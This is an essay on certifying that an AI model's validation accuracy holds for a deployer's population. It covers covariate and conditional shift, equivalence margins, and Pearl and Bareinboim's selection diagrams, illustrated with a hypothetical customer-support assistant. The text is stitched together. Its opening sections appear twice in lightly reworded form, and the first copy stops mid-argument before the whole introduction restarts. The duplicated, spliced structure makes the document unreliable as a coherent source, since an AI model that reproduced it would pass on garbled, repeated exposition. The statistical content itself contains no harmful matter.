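# Certifying that deployment inputs match a model's validation conditions

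## What it means for inputs to match

Validation means testing an AI system before it is used, on a sample of inputs for which someone can judge whether the output was right. Deployment is the system's use by customers, patients or staff, whose inputs nobody chose in advance. A validation result such as "92% correct" is an average over the tested inputs, and the test alone cannot establish that the average will hold on other inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky recount in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) that hundreds of US hospitals ran a sepsis-warning model from the records company Epic, and that an outside evaluation found it substantially worse in use than Epic had claimed.

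A deployer, the organisation that puts a system in front of users, would like a firmer assurance than the vendor's average. It would like a certificate, which is a signed, dated statement that a named validation result holds for a named deployment population within a stated margin, with the evidence and assumptions behind it. The certificate depends on the deployment inputs "matching" the validation conditions, but people use "matching" to mean at least three different things. These are easy to confuse, and a deployer can have good evidence that inputs match in one sense when they don't match in the others.

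### A support assistant and its two populations

Suppose the developer of a customer-support assistant built on a language model ran it on 2,000 prompts of four kinds, and reviewers labelled each answer correct or incorrect. A retailer that now wants to use the assistant has a log of its own customers' messages and can sort them into the same four kinds, but the log has no labels showing whether the assistant would answer those messages correctly.

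| Kind of prompt | Validation prompts | Share in validation | Accuracy in validation | Share at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 1,000 | 50% | 96% | 20% |
| Technical | 600 | 30% | 92% | 30% |
| Complaints | 300 | 15% | 85% | 20% |
| Non-English | 100 | 5% | 70% | 30% |

The assistant's overall accuracy in validation is 91.9%. The retailer's share of non-English prompts is six times the developer's, and the assistant is least accurate on these prompts, at 70%. That figure is also the least certain because it comes from only 100 prompts, which gives it a sampling error of roughly nine points either way, compared with a little over one point for billing prompts.

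Some notation makes the problem exact. P is the validation population, meaning the inputs and circumstances from which the validation results came. Q is the deployment population, the inputs and circumstances the deployer's system will meet. X is an input as someone has recorded it: the text of a prompt, or only its category. The system turns X into an output, and Y is the outcome, here whether that output is correct. In a safety evaluation Y would be whether the output is harmful. Write p(x) and q(x) for the share of each population that consists of input x, and r_P(x) and r_Q(x) for the chance of a bad outcome on that input in each. The average errors are then

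R_P = Σ p(x) × r_P(x)  and  R_Q = Σ q(x) × r_Q(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs. Accuracy is one minus the error, so R_P for the assistant is about 8.1%.

Strictly, 8.1% is an estimate of R_P, because the 2,000 prompts are only a sample from P. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call the sample figure the empirical error and the population figure the expected error. They give sufficient conditions for inferring the expected error from the empirical error: the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. The US standards institute NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), draws a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions.

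Neither step supports a conclusion about Q. The retailer's customers were never part of the universe from which the developer drew, and calling their prompts "similar" assumes what needs to be shown. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the move to other distributions as a separate inference, extrapolation, with its own conditions. In their main example, researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences in how the pictures were collected, but the ranking of the models held. So a deployer who only wants to know which of two models is better needs to show less than one who wants to certify that a particular model gets 92% right.

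### When the mix changes and when the outcomes change

The gap between the two average errors splits into two parts:

R_Q − R_P = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] × r_P(x) + Σ q(x) × [r_Q(x) − r_P(x)].

In the first sum, the error on each input stays at its validation value and only the mix of inputs changes. In the second, the mix stays at its deployment value and the error on each input changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses this split to diagnose models whose performance has declined.

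Covariate shift means that only the mix of inputs differs, so r_Q(x) = r_P(x) for every input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. The definition of a cat stays the same even though the pictures differ. The retailer's extra non-English prompts are also covariate shift, provided the assistant is as likely to get a given question right for the retailer's customers as for the people behind the validation set. If that condition holds, the change of mix alone lowers accuracy by about seven points.

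Conditional shift (also called "concept shift" or "outcome shift") occurs when the same recorded input has a different chance of a good outcome in deployment than it had in validation. Suppose the reviewers judged billing answers against a 30-day refund window, but the retailer allows only 14 days. A customer asks whether she can return a lamp after three weeks. Her prompt matches one from the validation set word for word, and the assistant gives the same answer as before, which is wrong under the 14-day window.

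Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, found that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard question-answering test set, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks. For example, "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" has different right answers in Tokyo and Shanghai. Even with a current copy of Wikipedia to search, systems were about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since the training data was collected than on questions whose answers had not.

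When the outcome is harm, the missing circumstance is often who the user is. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) had a language model score the same health and finance advice twice, once without information about the user and once with a user profile. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the score from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) made a similar comparison using real conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The judge rated about one in five health conversations as high-risk when it saw only the conversation. Adding what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points.

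Both studies use a language model as judge, so the exact effect sizes are somewhat uncertain, and neither compares a validation population with a deployment population. Still, the results seem to imply that a certificate can't rely on matching prompts alone. If the validation prompts came from mostly healthy people and the deployer serves people with chronic illnesses, the rates of harm could be quite different even if the two sets of prompts were identical.

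Whether a change counts as covariate or conditional shift depends partly on which details of the input are recorded. Suppose the developer's non-English prompts were mostly Spanish, the retailer's are mostly Polish, and the assistant is worse at Polish. If X includes the language, this is covariate shift, because the mix of recorded inputs has changed. If X includes only the category "non-English", it is conditional shift, because the error rate is higher on the same recorded input. Cai and colleagues' method accepts any chosen summary of the input in place of X, and the split between the two kinds of shift changes accordingly. Recording more detail can therefore turn conditional shift into covariate shift, which is easier to handle, but each extra detail leaves fewer validation prompts of each kind. Even detailed records can miss differences between inputs. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026),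 in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, observe that a job applicant can be well represented on every recorded feature and still differ in circumstances that nobody recorded.

Real deployments usually mix changes in the inputs with changes in how outcomes depend on them. Cai and colleagues' opening example is a model that predicts employment from census data, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly. People with the same recorded demographics may have different chances of a job there. Maryland may also have kinds of people who barely appear in the West Virginia data, so the model's expected loss for them, r_P(x), can't be estimated from that data. Reweighting the old data may be enough for the first problem, while the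 other two probably require new data from Maryland.

### Three claims under one phrase

**Equal inputs.** The strictest reading of "the inputs match" is that p(x) = q(x) for every x: the deployment prompts could have come from the same source as the validation prompts. Between real groups of users this is rarely even roughly true. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real queries to OpenAI models, using a similarity score on which values near 0 mean a large shift. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places 0.05. (Their headline figure, a "73% average loss", is easy to misread. It is how often a model tuned on one group's prompts lost a head-to-head comparison with a twin tuned on the target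 group's prompts. It is not a fall in accuracy.)

Even if the retailer had exactly the developer's mix of prompts, the developer's average accuracy would carry over only if the relation between inputs and outcomes were also unchanged. If the 14-day refund window lowered billing accuracy from 96% to 80%, overall accuracy would drop to just under 84%, with no difference between the two sets of inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists a changed relation to outcomes with the same inputs as a standard type of shift.

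Equality isn't necessary either. Another deployer might be a router manufacturer whose customers send only technical questions in English. Its mix of inputs would be very different from the developer's, but if the assistant is still 92% accurate on technical prompts, its accuracy for this deployer would be within 0.2 percentage points of the 91.9% in validation.

Differences between deployment and validation inputs matter only if they affect the model's error. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, call a feature a prediction error modifier if the model's average error varies with it. Prompt category is clearly one for the assistant, since the error ranges from 4% to 30% across categories. The day of the week probably isn't, and if it isn't, a deployer with busier weekends doesn't need to correct for that difference.

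**Tested range.** Engineers often use "match" in a weaker sense, to mean that every deployment input falls inside the range the tests covered. For systems with few input dimensions, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, suggests laying a grid over the application area and checking whether each cell contains data. For open-ended applications, it allows qualitative reasoning instead, along with a plan for logging new situations during operation. The number of cells is the product of the number of values of each factor, so it grows quickly as factors are added. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) starts from this growth. Six factors with ten values each make a million cells, compared with the assistant's 2,000 prompts.

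The retailer passes this check because each of the four categories has validation prompts, but it still faces the seven-point loss. A deployer with only non-English customers would also pass, at 70% accuracy. A coverage check shows which inputs have some validation evidence but doesn't measure how often each will occur in deployment, so it can only place average accuracy between that of the worst category and that of the best. For the assistant, that range is 70% to 96%, and even this holds only if there is no conditional shift and the four validation accuracies are exact.

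I would not conclude that coverage is useless.

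## What it means for inputs to match

Validation tests an AI system before it is used, on a sample of inputs for which someone can judge whether the output is right. In deployment, customers, patients or staff use the system on inputs that nobody chose in advance. A validation result such as "92% correct" is an average over the tested inputs, and the test alone cannot establish that the average will hold on other inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) recounts that hundreds of US hospitals ran a sepsis-warning model from the records company Epic, and that an outside evaluation found it substantially worse in use than Epic had claimed.

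The deployer, the organisation that puts a system in front of users, would like a certificate, which is firmer than the vendor's average. A certificate is a signed, dated statement that a named validation result holds for a named deployment population within a stated margin, with the evidence and assumptions behind it. It depends on the deployment inputs "matching" the validation conditions, but people use "matching" for at least three different claims, and a deployer can have good evidence for one while the others are false.

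### A support assistant and its two populations

Suppose a developer ran a language-model customer-support assistant on 2,000 prompts of four kinds, and reviewers labelled each answer correct or incorrect. A retailer that wants to use the assistant has a log of its own customers' messages. It can sort the messages into the same four kinds, but they have no labels because nobody has checked whether the assistant would answer them correctly.

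| Kind of prompt | Validation prompts | Share in validation | Accuracy in validation | Share at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 1,000 | 50% | 96% | 20% |
| Technical | 600 | 30% | 92% | 30% |
| Complaints | 300 | 15% | 85% | 20% |
| Non-English | 100 | 5% | 70% | 30% |

Overall accuracy in validation is 91.9%. The assistant does worst on non-English prompts, and the retailer's share of these is six times the developer's. The evidence is also weakest for these prompts. Their 70% accuracy was measured on only 100 prompts, so it has a sampling error of roughly nine points either way, compared with a little over one point for billing.

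Some notation makes the problem exact. P is the validation population, meaning the inputs and circumstances from which the validation results came. Q is the deployment population, the inputs and circumstances the deployer's system will meet. X is an input as someone has recorded it: the full text of a prompt, or only its category. The system turns the input into an output, and Y is the outcome, here whether that output is correct. In a safety evaluation Y would be whether the output is harmful. Write p(x) and q(x) for the share of each population that consists of input x, and r_P(x) and r_Q(x) for the chance of a bad outcome on that input in each. The average errors are then

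R_P = Σ p(x) × r_P(x)  and  R_Q = Σ q(x) × r_Q(x),

where the sums run over all inputs. Accuracy is one minus the error, so R_P for the assistant is about 8.1%.

Strictly, 8.1% is an estimate of R_P, because the 2,000 prompts are only a sample from P. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call the sample figure the empirical error and the population figure the expected error. They say the expected error can be inferred from the empirical error if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions.

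Neither step extends to Q. The developer did not sample from a population that included the retailer's customers, and calling their prompts "similar" assumes what has to be shown. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the move to other distributions as a separate inference, extrapolation, with its own conditions. They give a discouraging example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set by mirroring the original collection procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences in how the pictures were collected. The ranking of the models held, though, so a deployer who only wants to know which of two models is better may need to show less than one who wants to certify that a particular model gets 92% right.

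### When the mix changes and when the outcomes change

The gap between the two average errors splits into two parts:

R_Q − R_P = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] × r_P(x) + Σ q(x) × [r_Q(x) − r_P(x)].

The left-hand sum keeps the error on each input at its validation value and changes only the mix of inputs. The right-hand sum keeps the mix at its deployment value and changes the error on each input. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the same split to diagnose models whose performance has dropped.

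In covariate shift, only the mix of inputs differs, so r_Q(x) = r_P(x) for every input x. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". The retailer's extra non-English prompts are also covariate shift if the assistant is as likely to get a given question right for the retailer's customers as for the people whose questions make up the validation set. In that case, the change of mix alone lowers accuracy by about seven points.

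Conditional shift, also called "concept shift" or "outcome shift", occurs when the same recorded input has a different chance of a good outcome in deployment than in validation. Suppose the reviewers judged billing answers against a 30-day refund window, but the retailer allows only 14 days. A customer asks whether she can return a lamp after three weeks. Her prompt matches one in the validation set word for word, and the assistant gives the same answer, which is wrong under the retailer's policy.

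*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) found that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard question-answering test set, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks. For example, the right answer to "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" is different in Tokyo and Shanghai. Systems that looked up answers in a current copy of Wikipedia were still about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since the systems' training data was collected than on questions whose answers had not.

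When the outcome is harm, the missing circumstance is often who the user is. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the same health and finance advice with and without a user profile. Adding the profile lowered the score for highly vulnerable users from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) ran a similar comparison on real conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The judge rated about one in five health conversations as high-risk when given only the conversation. Adding what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points.

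Both studies use a language model as judge, so the exact effect sizes may be unreliable, and neither compares a validation population with a deployment population. Still, the results strongly suggest that a certificate can't rely on matching prompts alone. If the people behind the validation prompts were mostly healthy and the deployer serves people with chronic illnesses, the rates of harm could be quite different even if the two sets of prompts were identical.

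Whether a change counts as covariate or conditional shift depends partly on which features of the input are recorded. Suppose the developer's non-English prompts were mostly Spanish, the retailer's are mostly Polish, and the assistant is worse at Polish. If X includes the language, this is covariate shift, because the mix of inputs has changed. If X records only "non-English", it is conditional shift, because the error rate is higher for the same recorded input. Cai and colleagues' method allows any chosen summary of the input to replace X, which changes the split between the two types of shift. Recording more detail can therefore turn conditional shift into covariate shift, which is easier to handle, but each extra detail leaves fewer validation prompts of each kind. No record is complete, and Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) observe in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial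 Intelligence Regulation* that a job applicant can match the reference data on every recorded feature and still differ in circumstances that nobody recorded.

A real deployment can differ in all of these ways at once. In Cai and colleagues' opening example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the old data could be enough. People with the same recorded demographics may have different chances of having a job in Maryland. Or Maryland may have kinds of people who barely appear in the West Virginia data, so r_P(x) cannot be estimated for them. The last two cases probably require new data from Maryland.

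### Three claims under one phrase

The strictest reading of "the inputs match" is that the two input distributions are equal: p(x) = q(x) for every x. Between real groups of users this is rarely even roughly true. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real queries to OpenAI models, using a similarity score on which values near 0 mean a large shift. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places 0.05. (Their headline figure, a "73% average loss", is easy to misread. It is how often a model tuned on one set of prompts lost a head-to-head comparison with a twin tuned on prompts from the target setting. It is not a fall in accuracy.)

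Suppose the retailer's mix of prompts exactly matched the developer's. The developer's average accuracy would be guaranteed to carry over only if outcomes given inputs were also unchanged. If the 14-day refund window lowered billing accuracy from 96% to 80%, overall accuracy would drop to just under 84%, even though the two sets of inputs did not differ. Otherwise careful work can leave out this second condition. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists "distributional validity" among the minimum requirements for a safety evaluation, meaning that the test inputs represent the deployment inputs, so that the measurement predicts what happens in deployment. Representative inputs justify that prediction only if there is no conditional shift.

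Equality isn't necessary either. Suppose another deployer, a router manufacturer, has customers who send only technical questions in English. Its mix of prompts is very different from the developer's, but if the assistant is still 92% accurate on technical prompts, its accuracy for this deployer is within a fifth of a point of the 91.9% measured in validation.

Differences between deployment and validation inputs matter if they affect the model's error. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) calls a feature a prediction error modifier if the model's average error varies with it. Prompt category is clearly one for the assistant, since its error ranges from 4% to 30% across categories. The day of the week probably isn't, and if it isn't, a deployer with busier weekends doesn't need to correct for them.

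Engineers often use "match" in a weaker sense, to mean that every deployment input falls inside the range that the tests covered. For systems with few input dimensions, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, suggests laying a grid over the application area and checking whether each cell contains data. Where coverage cannot be established quantitatively, as in open-world applications, it allows qualitative reasoning, along with a plan for handling new situations during operation, such as logging them. The number of cells grows quickly as factors are added, because it is the product of the numbers of values that each factor can take. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) defines deployment conditions in a way that produces the same growth. Six factors with ten values each make a million cells, compared with the assistant's 2,000 prompts.

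The retailer passes this check on the four categories because each has validation prompts, but it still faces the seven-point loss. A deployer with only non-English customers would also pass, even though the assistant's accuracy would be 70%. A range does not show how often each kind of input will occur, so coverage only limits average accuracy to between that of the worst category and that of the best. For the assistant, those limits are 70% and 96%, and even they assume that there is no conditional shift and that the four validation accuracies are exact. Coverage is still worth checking because there is no validation result to carry over for inputs outside the tested range.

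A certificate needs to claim that performance in deployment, R_Q, differs from R_P by no more than an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as a match. Someone has to set this margin before seeing the data, since afterwards it is too easy to pick a number that the system meets. With a margin of two points, the router manufacturer passes, but the retailer fails even on the generous assumption that every category keeps its accuracy. Average performance can also fall within the margin while a group of users gets poor results. A deployer with exactly the developer's mix and outcomes would meet any margin, yet its non-English customers would still get a wrong answer three times in ten. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* partly addresses these problems by having a domain expert choose two thresholds in advance: the smallest performance shift worth caring about and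 the smallest subgroup worth checking.

### Who holds what

Different parties can estimate different quantities in the split of R_Q − R_P. The developer usually has the validation prompts and their labels, so it can estimate p(x) and r_P(x). The deployer has the live inputs, so it can estimate q(x). Nobody can estimate r_Q(x) directly until someone labels outcomes in deployment. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh write in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) that, without such labels, estimating performance in the new population relies on an untestable assumption that outcomes do not depend on the population once the features are known.

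Some developers have live inputs, but these may not be the relevant ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers forecast the behaviour of new models mainly from de-identified ChatGPT traffic. They excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and from the API, which other companies use to build products such as a retailer's assistant. They note that their estimates best represent the traffic they included.

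The parties could pool their information, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes information sharing between model developers, hosting platforms and other actors in the chain as limited. For the assistant, they could do this without sharing raw prompts. If the developer provides the first four columns of the table and defines the categories clearly enough for the retailer to sort its own log by them, the retailer can fill in the fifth column and work out the effect of the change in mix. If the developer publishes only the 91.9%, the retailer has nothing to compare its own customers with, however well it knows them.

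## Selection diagrams and which differences matter

The retailer can apply the developer's table to its own mix of prompts only if accuracy within each category is the same for its customers. It has no labels to check this, so any reason to expect it must come from knowledge of how prompts, answers and verdicts on answers are produced. A causal graph is one way to record that knowledge.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, built a theory of this kind to determine whether a treatment effect found in a randomised trial on one population holds in another. They observe that methodologists had long lists of "threats" to such inferences but rarely stated the assumptions that would justify one, partly because explicit assumptions attract criticism. Inviting such criticism is an advantage for a certificate, because readers can dispute an assumption only if it is stated.

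### From causal graphs to a transport formula

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each node has a mechanism, a function that sets the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors not shown in the graph. The strong assumptions are in the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow from A to B means assuming that A has no direct influence on B.

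Two variables can be statistically related through any path between them, whichever way its arrows point. Holding the right variables fixed blocks a path. If a customer's language affects the wording of her prompt, and the wording affects the answer, then among prompts with identical wording her language does not help predict the answer any further. Holding a common cause fixed also blocks the path through it. A path that runs into a common effect is blocked by default, but conditioning on that effect, or on anything downstream of it, opens the path. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one coin landed tails, seeing heads on one means the other is tails. A set of variables "d-separates" two nodes if it blocks every path between them, and the two nodes are then independent given that set.

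A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes, usually drawn as squares and labelled S, that mark where two populations, P and Q, may differ. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's mechanism, or the background factors feeding it, may differ between P and Q. No arrow means that both are the same. An analyst who puts a selection node on every variable has not assumed that any mechanism is shared, so cannot carry any result over from one population to the other.

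Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables s-admissible if it d-separates S from the outcome once the analyst has deleted all arrows into the treatment. (The deletion reflects the trial, in which the experimenter and not the patient decides who gets treated.) If the diagram is right and the set is s-admissible, then people with the same values on those variables have the same chance of the outcome under treatment in both populations. This is conditional transportability, the assumption that, given the measured features, outcomes do not depend on which population an input came from. When the set consists of features fixed before treatment, the result for Q follows from the transport formula:

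Pr_Q(outcome | do(treatment)) = Σ q(z) × Pr_P(outcome | do(treatment), z).

Here z runs over the groups that the measured features define, and do(treatment) means that everyone receives the treatment. The formula takes the result for each group from P and averages these results over Q's mix of groups. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input found in Q has some chance of appearing in P. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2022) lists both conditions among the field's standard assumptions, as "conditional exchangeability for study selection" and "positivity of selection".

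### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

In Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the result in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, they can take the effect at each age in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's age distribution. The problem is harder if they have data on language proficiency but not age. Proficiency rises with age but doesn't itself affect how people respond to treatment. If New Yorkers are more proficient, the researchers have to decide whether to reweight the Los Angeles results by proficiency.

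Suppose 80% of younger people and 40% of older people recover under treatment, and Los Angeles has equal numbers of each, so 60% recover overall. Suppose also that 20% of the younger people there and 80% of the older ones are proficient. The trial would then show recovery in 48% of proficient people and 72% of the others. If 65% of New Yorkers are proficient, compared with 50% of people in Los Angeles, reweighting by proficiency gives a predicted recovery rate of 56.4% in New York.

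That prediction is too low if New York has the same age distribution as Los Angeles but its younger residents learn sooner, so that half of them are proficient. The correct figure is then the unadjusted 60%. The prediction is too high if proficiency is related to age exactly as in Los Angeles but three quarters of New Yorkers are older, in which case 50% will recover. Reweighting would be correct if proficiency itself determined the response. The researchers would see the same trial results and the same 65% in all three cases.

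The errors follow from the graph. If New Yorkers learn sooner, S points to proficiency, and the path to recovery is S → proficiency ← age → recovery. Proficiency is a common effect on this path, so sorting people by proficiency opens the path, which is otherwise blocked. If New Yorkers are older, S points to age, and the path S → age → recovery is open even when the researchers sort by proficiency. Pearl and Bareinboim's *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011) points out that a diagram in which the recorded variable is the real cause and one in which it is only a proxy can be statistically indistinguishable, although the result transports in only one of them. To choose between the diagrams, the researchers would need to know why New Yorkers are more proficient, and a larger sample would not help.

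### A diagram for the support assistant

In the support assistant's diagram, arrows run from the customer to the prompt, from the prompt to the model's answer, and from the answer to the outcome. The system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the model, and the documents that a search step retrieves also have arrows into the answer. The prompt has an arrow into the documents because it determines what the search finds. It also has an arrow directly into the outcome, since the same answer can be right for one question and wrong for another. The standard of correctness, such as the refund policy, has an arrow into the outcome too.

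The treatment here is running the assistant. The developer ran it on every validation prompt, so no customer trait affected who received it, and the diagram has no arrows into the treatment to delete. S-admissibility then reduces to ordinary d-separation of S from the outcome, and the transport formula becomes R_Q = Σ q(x) × r_P(x).

Version pinning means that the retailer runs exactly the model the developer tested, rather than whichever model the provider currently offers under the same product name. It justifies leaving out the arrow from S to the answer, because the same prompt, system prompt and documents then produce the same distribution of answers in both populations. Degtiar and Rose list the equivalent condition for trials, that both populations get the same version of the treatment. The pin has to cover settings such as sampling temperature as well as the model's weights, and it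 doesn't address differences that enter anywhere else.

**A selection node on the prompt mix.** Suppose the retailer's customers ask different questions and nothing else differs. Holding the prompt fixed blocks the path from S through the prompt to the outcome, so the result transports. The data required are the developer's accuracy for each category and the retailer's unlabelled log, and the forecast is

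0.20 × 96% + 0.30 × 92% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.30 × 70% = 84.8%.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines deployment-weighted scores for language models in the same way and explicitly assumes covariate shift. The next section covers how to estimate such scores well.

The calculation holds the category fixed rather than the full prompt, so it is valid only if S affects nothing but how many prompts fall in each category. In the earlier example of Spanish and Polish prompts, S also affects the wording within the category. The category therefore doesn't block every path from S to the outcome, and "non-English" is as poor a guide as language proficiency was in New York.

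**A selection node on an unrecorded trait.** Some of the retailer's customers bought through marketplace sellers, who have their own refund rules. These customers ask more billing questions than others and rarely mention where they bought, and the standard answer is often wrong for them. Suppose the assistant answers 98% of billing questions correctly for direct buyers and 48% for marketplace buyers. If marketplace buyers send 4% of the billing prompts, billing accuracy is 96%, as in the developer's table. If they send 40%, billing accuracy is 78%, and the forecast of 84.8% is 3.6 points too high.

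The result cannot be transported using prompts alone, because the path from S through the type of buyer to the outcome stays open however finely the retailer sorts its prompts. If both companies can look up the type of buyer, they can add it to the categories and use the formula again, but the developer's figure for marketplace buyers would come from only 40 prompts, with a sampling error of about 15 points either way. If they can't look it up, the retailer has to label some of its own traffic.

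An unrecorded trait can also make the forecast wrong when S points only to the prompt, the case that looked safe. Say both companies have the same share of marketplace buyers, but the retailer has a self-service page that settles direct buyers' refund questions before they open the chat. Most of the remaining billing prompts may then come from marketplace buyers. The prompt is a common effect of the self-service page and the type of buyer, so sorting by prompt opens the path S → prompt ← type of buyer → outcome. The 84.8% forecast therefore also assumes that no unrecorded trait affects both what people ask and whether the answer is right for them. This seems doubtful to me as a default for a support desk, and the deployer should have to argue for it.

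Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, describe a medical case with the same structure. A model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, and prescribing policy varies between hospitals. Conditioning on aspirin use opens a path from the hospital's policy through smoking to cancer. So does conditioning on chest pain, because aspirin relieves it. Among predictions that simply condition on recorded features, only the base rate of cancer, which uses none of them, stays valid across hospitals. They instead build a predictor that leaves out the prescribing mechanism. That can help a developer, but a retailer certifying a finished assistant still needs either the missing trait or its own labels.

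**A selection node on retrieved documents or tools.** The documents lie between the prompt and the answer, much as a biomarker can lie between a drug and a disease in another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples. There the right weights are the biomarker levels that follow treatment in the new population. The corresponding formula for the assistant is

R_Q = Σ q(x) × Σ q(d | x) × r_P(x, d),

where d is what the search retrieves, q(d | x) is how often it retrieves that for prompt x at the retailer, and r_P(x, d) is the validation error for that combination. The result transports if the developer recorded the documents behind each answer, the retailer logs its own, and the two sets overlap.

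The retailer's help pages were not in the validation run, so the two sets of documents won't literally overlap. They might overlap under a coarser description, such as whether the retrieved passage contains the relevant rule. Suppose billing accuracy in validation was 99% when the passage contained the rule and 39% when it didn't, and the search found the rule 95% of the time. That gives the 96% in the table. If the retailer's search finds the rule only 75% of the time, billing accuracy falls to 84%. The retailer can measure that 75% without grading any answers, but the forecast is right only if nothing else about the documents affects accuracy, and help pages that contradict each other would violate that assumption.

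The same reasoning applies to tools, such as an order-lookup service, and the retailer would also need to log their replies. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) counts retrieved context and tool calls among the data of a deployed language model, alongside prompts and ratings. The system prompt is harder to handle because the developer used one and the retailer will use another, which leaves no overlap and nothing to reweight. The retailer has to either assume that the change is harmless or rerun the pinned model with the new system prompt and label the new answers.

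**A selection node on the standard of correctness.** If the retailer's refund window is 14 days instead of 30, S points directly at the outcome, because the same answer can be graded differently. No feature of the prompt, customer or documents can block a one-arrow path, so the old verdicts on the affected questions do not transport. If the model, system prompt and documents are unchanged, the retailer can still regrade the developer's saved billing answers against its own policy and apply the formula to the new grades. If billing accuracy drops to 80%, as in the earlier example, the forecast for the retailer becomes 81.6%.

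An automated judge can change the grading standard without anyone deciding to change it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates a cheap judge against trusted labels, then tests whether the calibration holds for other configurations of a language model. It failed for one configuration, leaving the estimated scores biased. The recommended fix is to recalibrate with trusted labels for that configuration or to use those labels alone. A retailer that grades its answers with the developer's judge would need a similar check.

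In practice a retailer will write its own system prompt, load its own help pages and apply its own policy, so the 91.9% is very weak evidence of how the assistant will perform there. A sensible plan is to run the pinned assistant, configured for the retailer, on the developer's 2,000 prompts and grade the answers by the retailer's rules. This removes the selection nodes on the system prompt, the documents and the standard, but leaves those on the prompt mix and the customers' unrecorded traits.

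### Assumptions that data cannot check

The conclusion depends on missing arrows, which the deployer may be unable to test. If S has no arrow into the documents, the same prompt should retrieve the same documents in both populations, and unlabelled logs can show whether it does. But without labels, the retailer can't test whether an arrow from S to the outcome is missing. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that locating the differences between two populations takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for one. They argue that any method of transferring results between populations depends on such knowledge, and that a diagram makes the assumptions explicit so that people can debate them.

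This is a fair defence of diagrams, but it doesn't make any particular diagram true, because drawing a graph doesn't make its missing arrows any more plausible. A certificate based on a diagram should therefore include a reason for each missing arrow. For missing arrows that can't be tested, it should also include a sensitivity analysis showing how far the result would move if the arrow should have been there.

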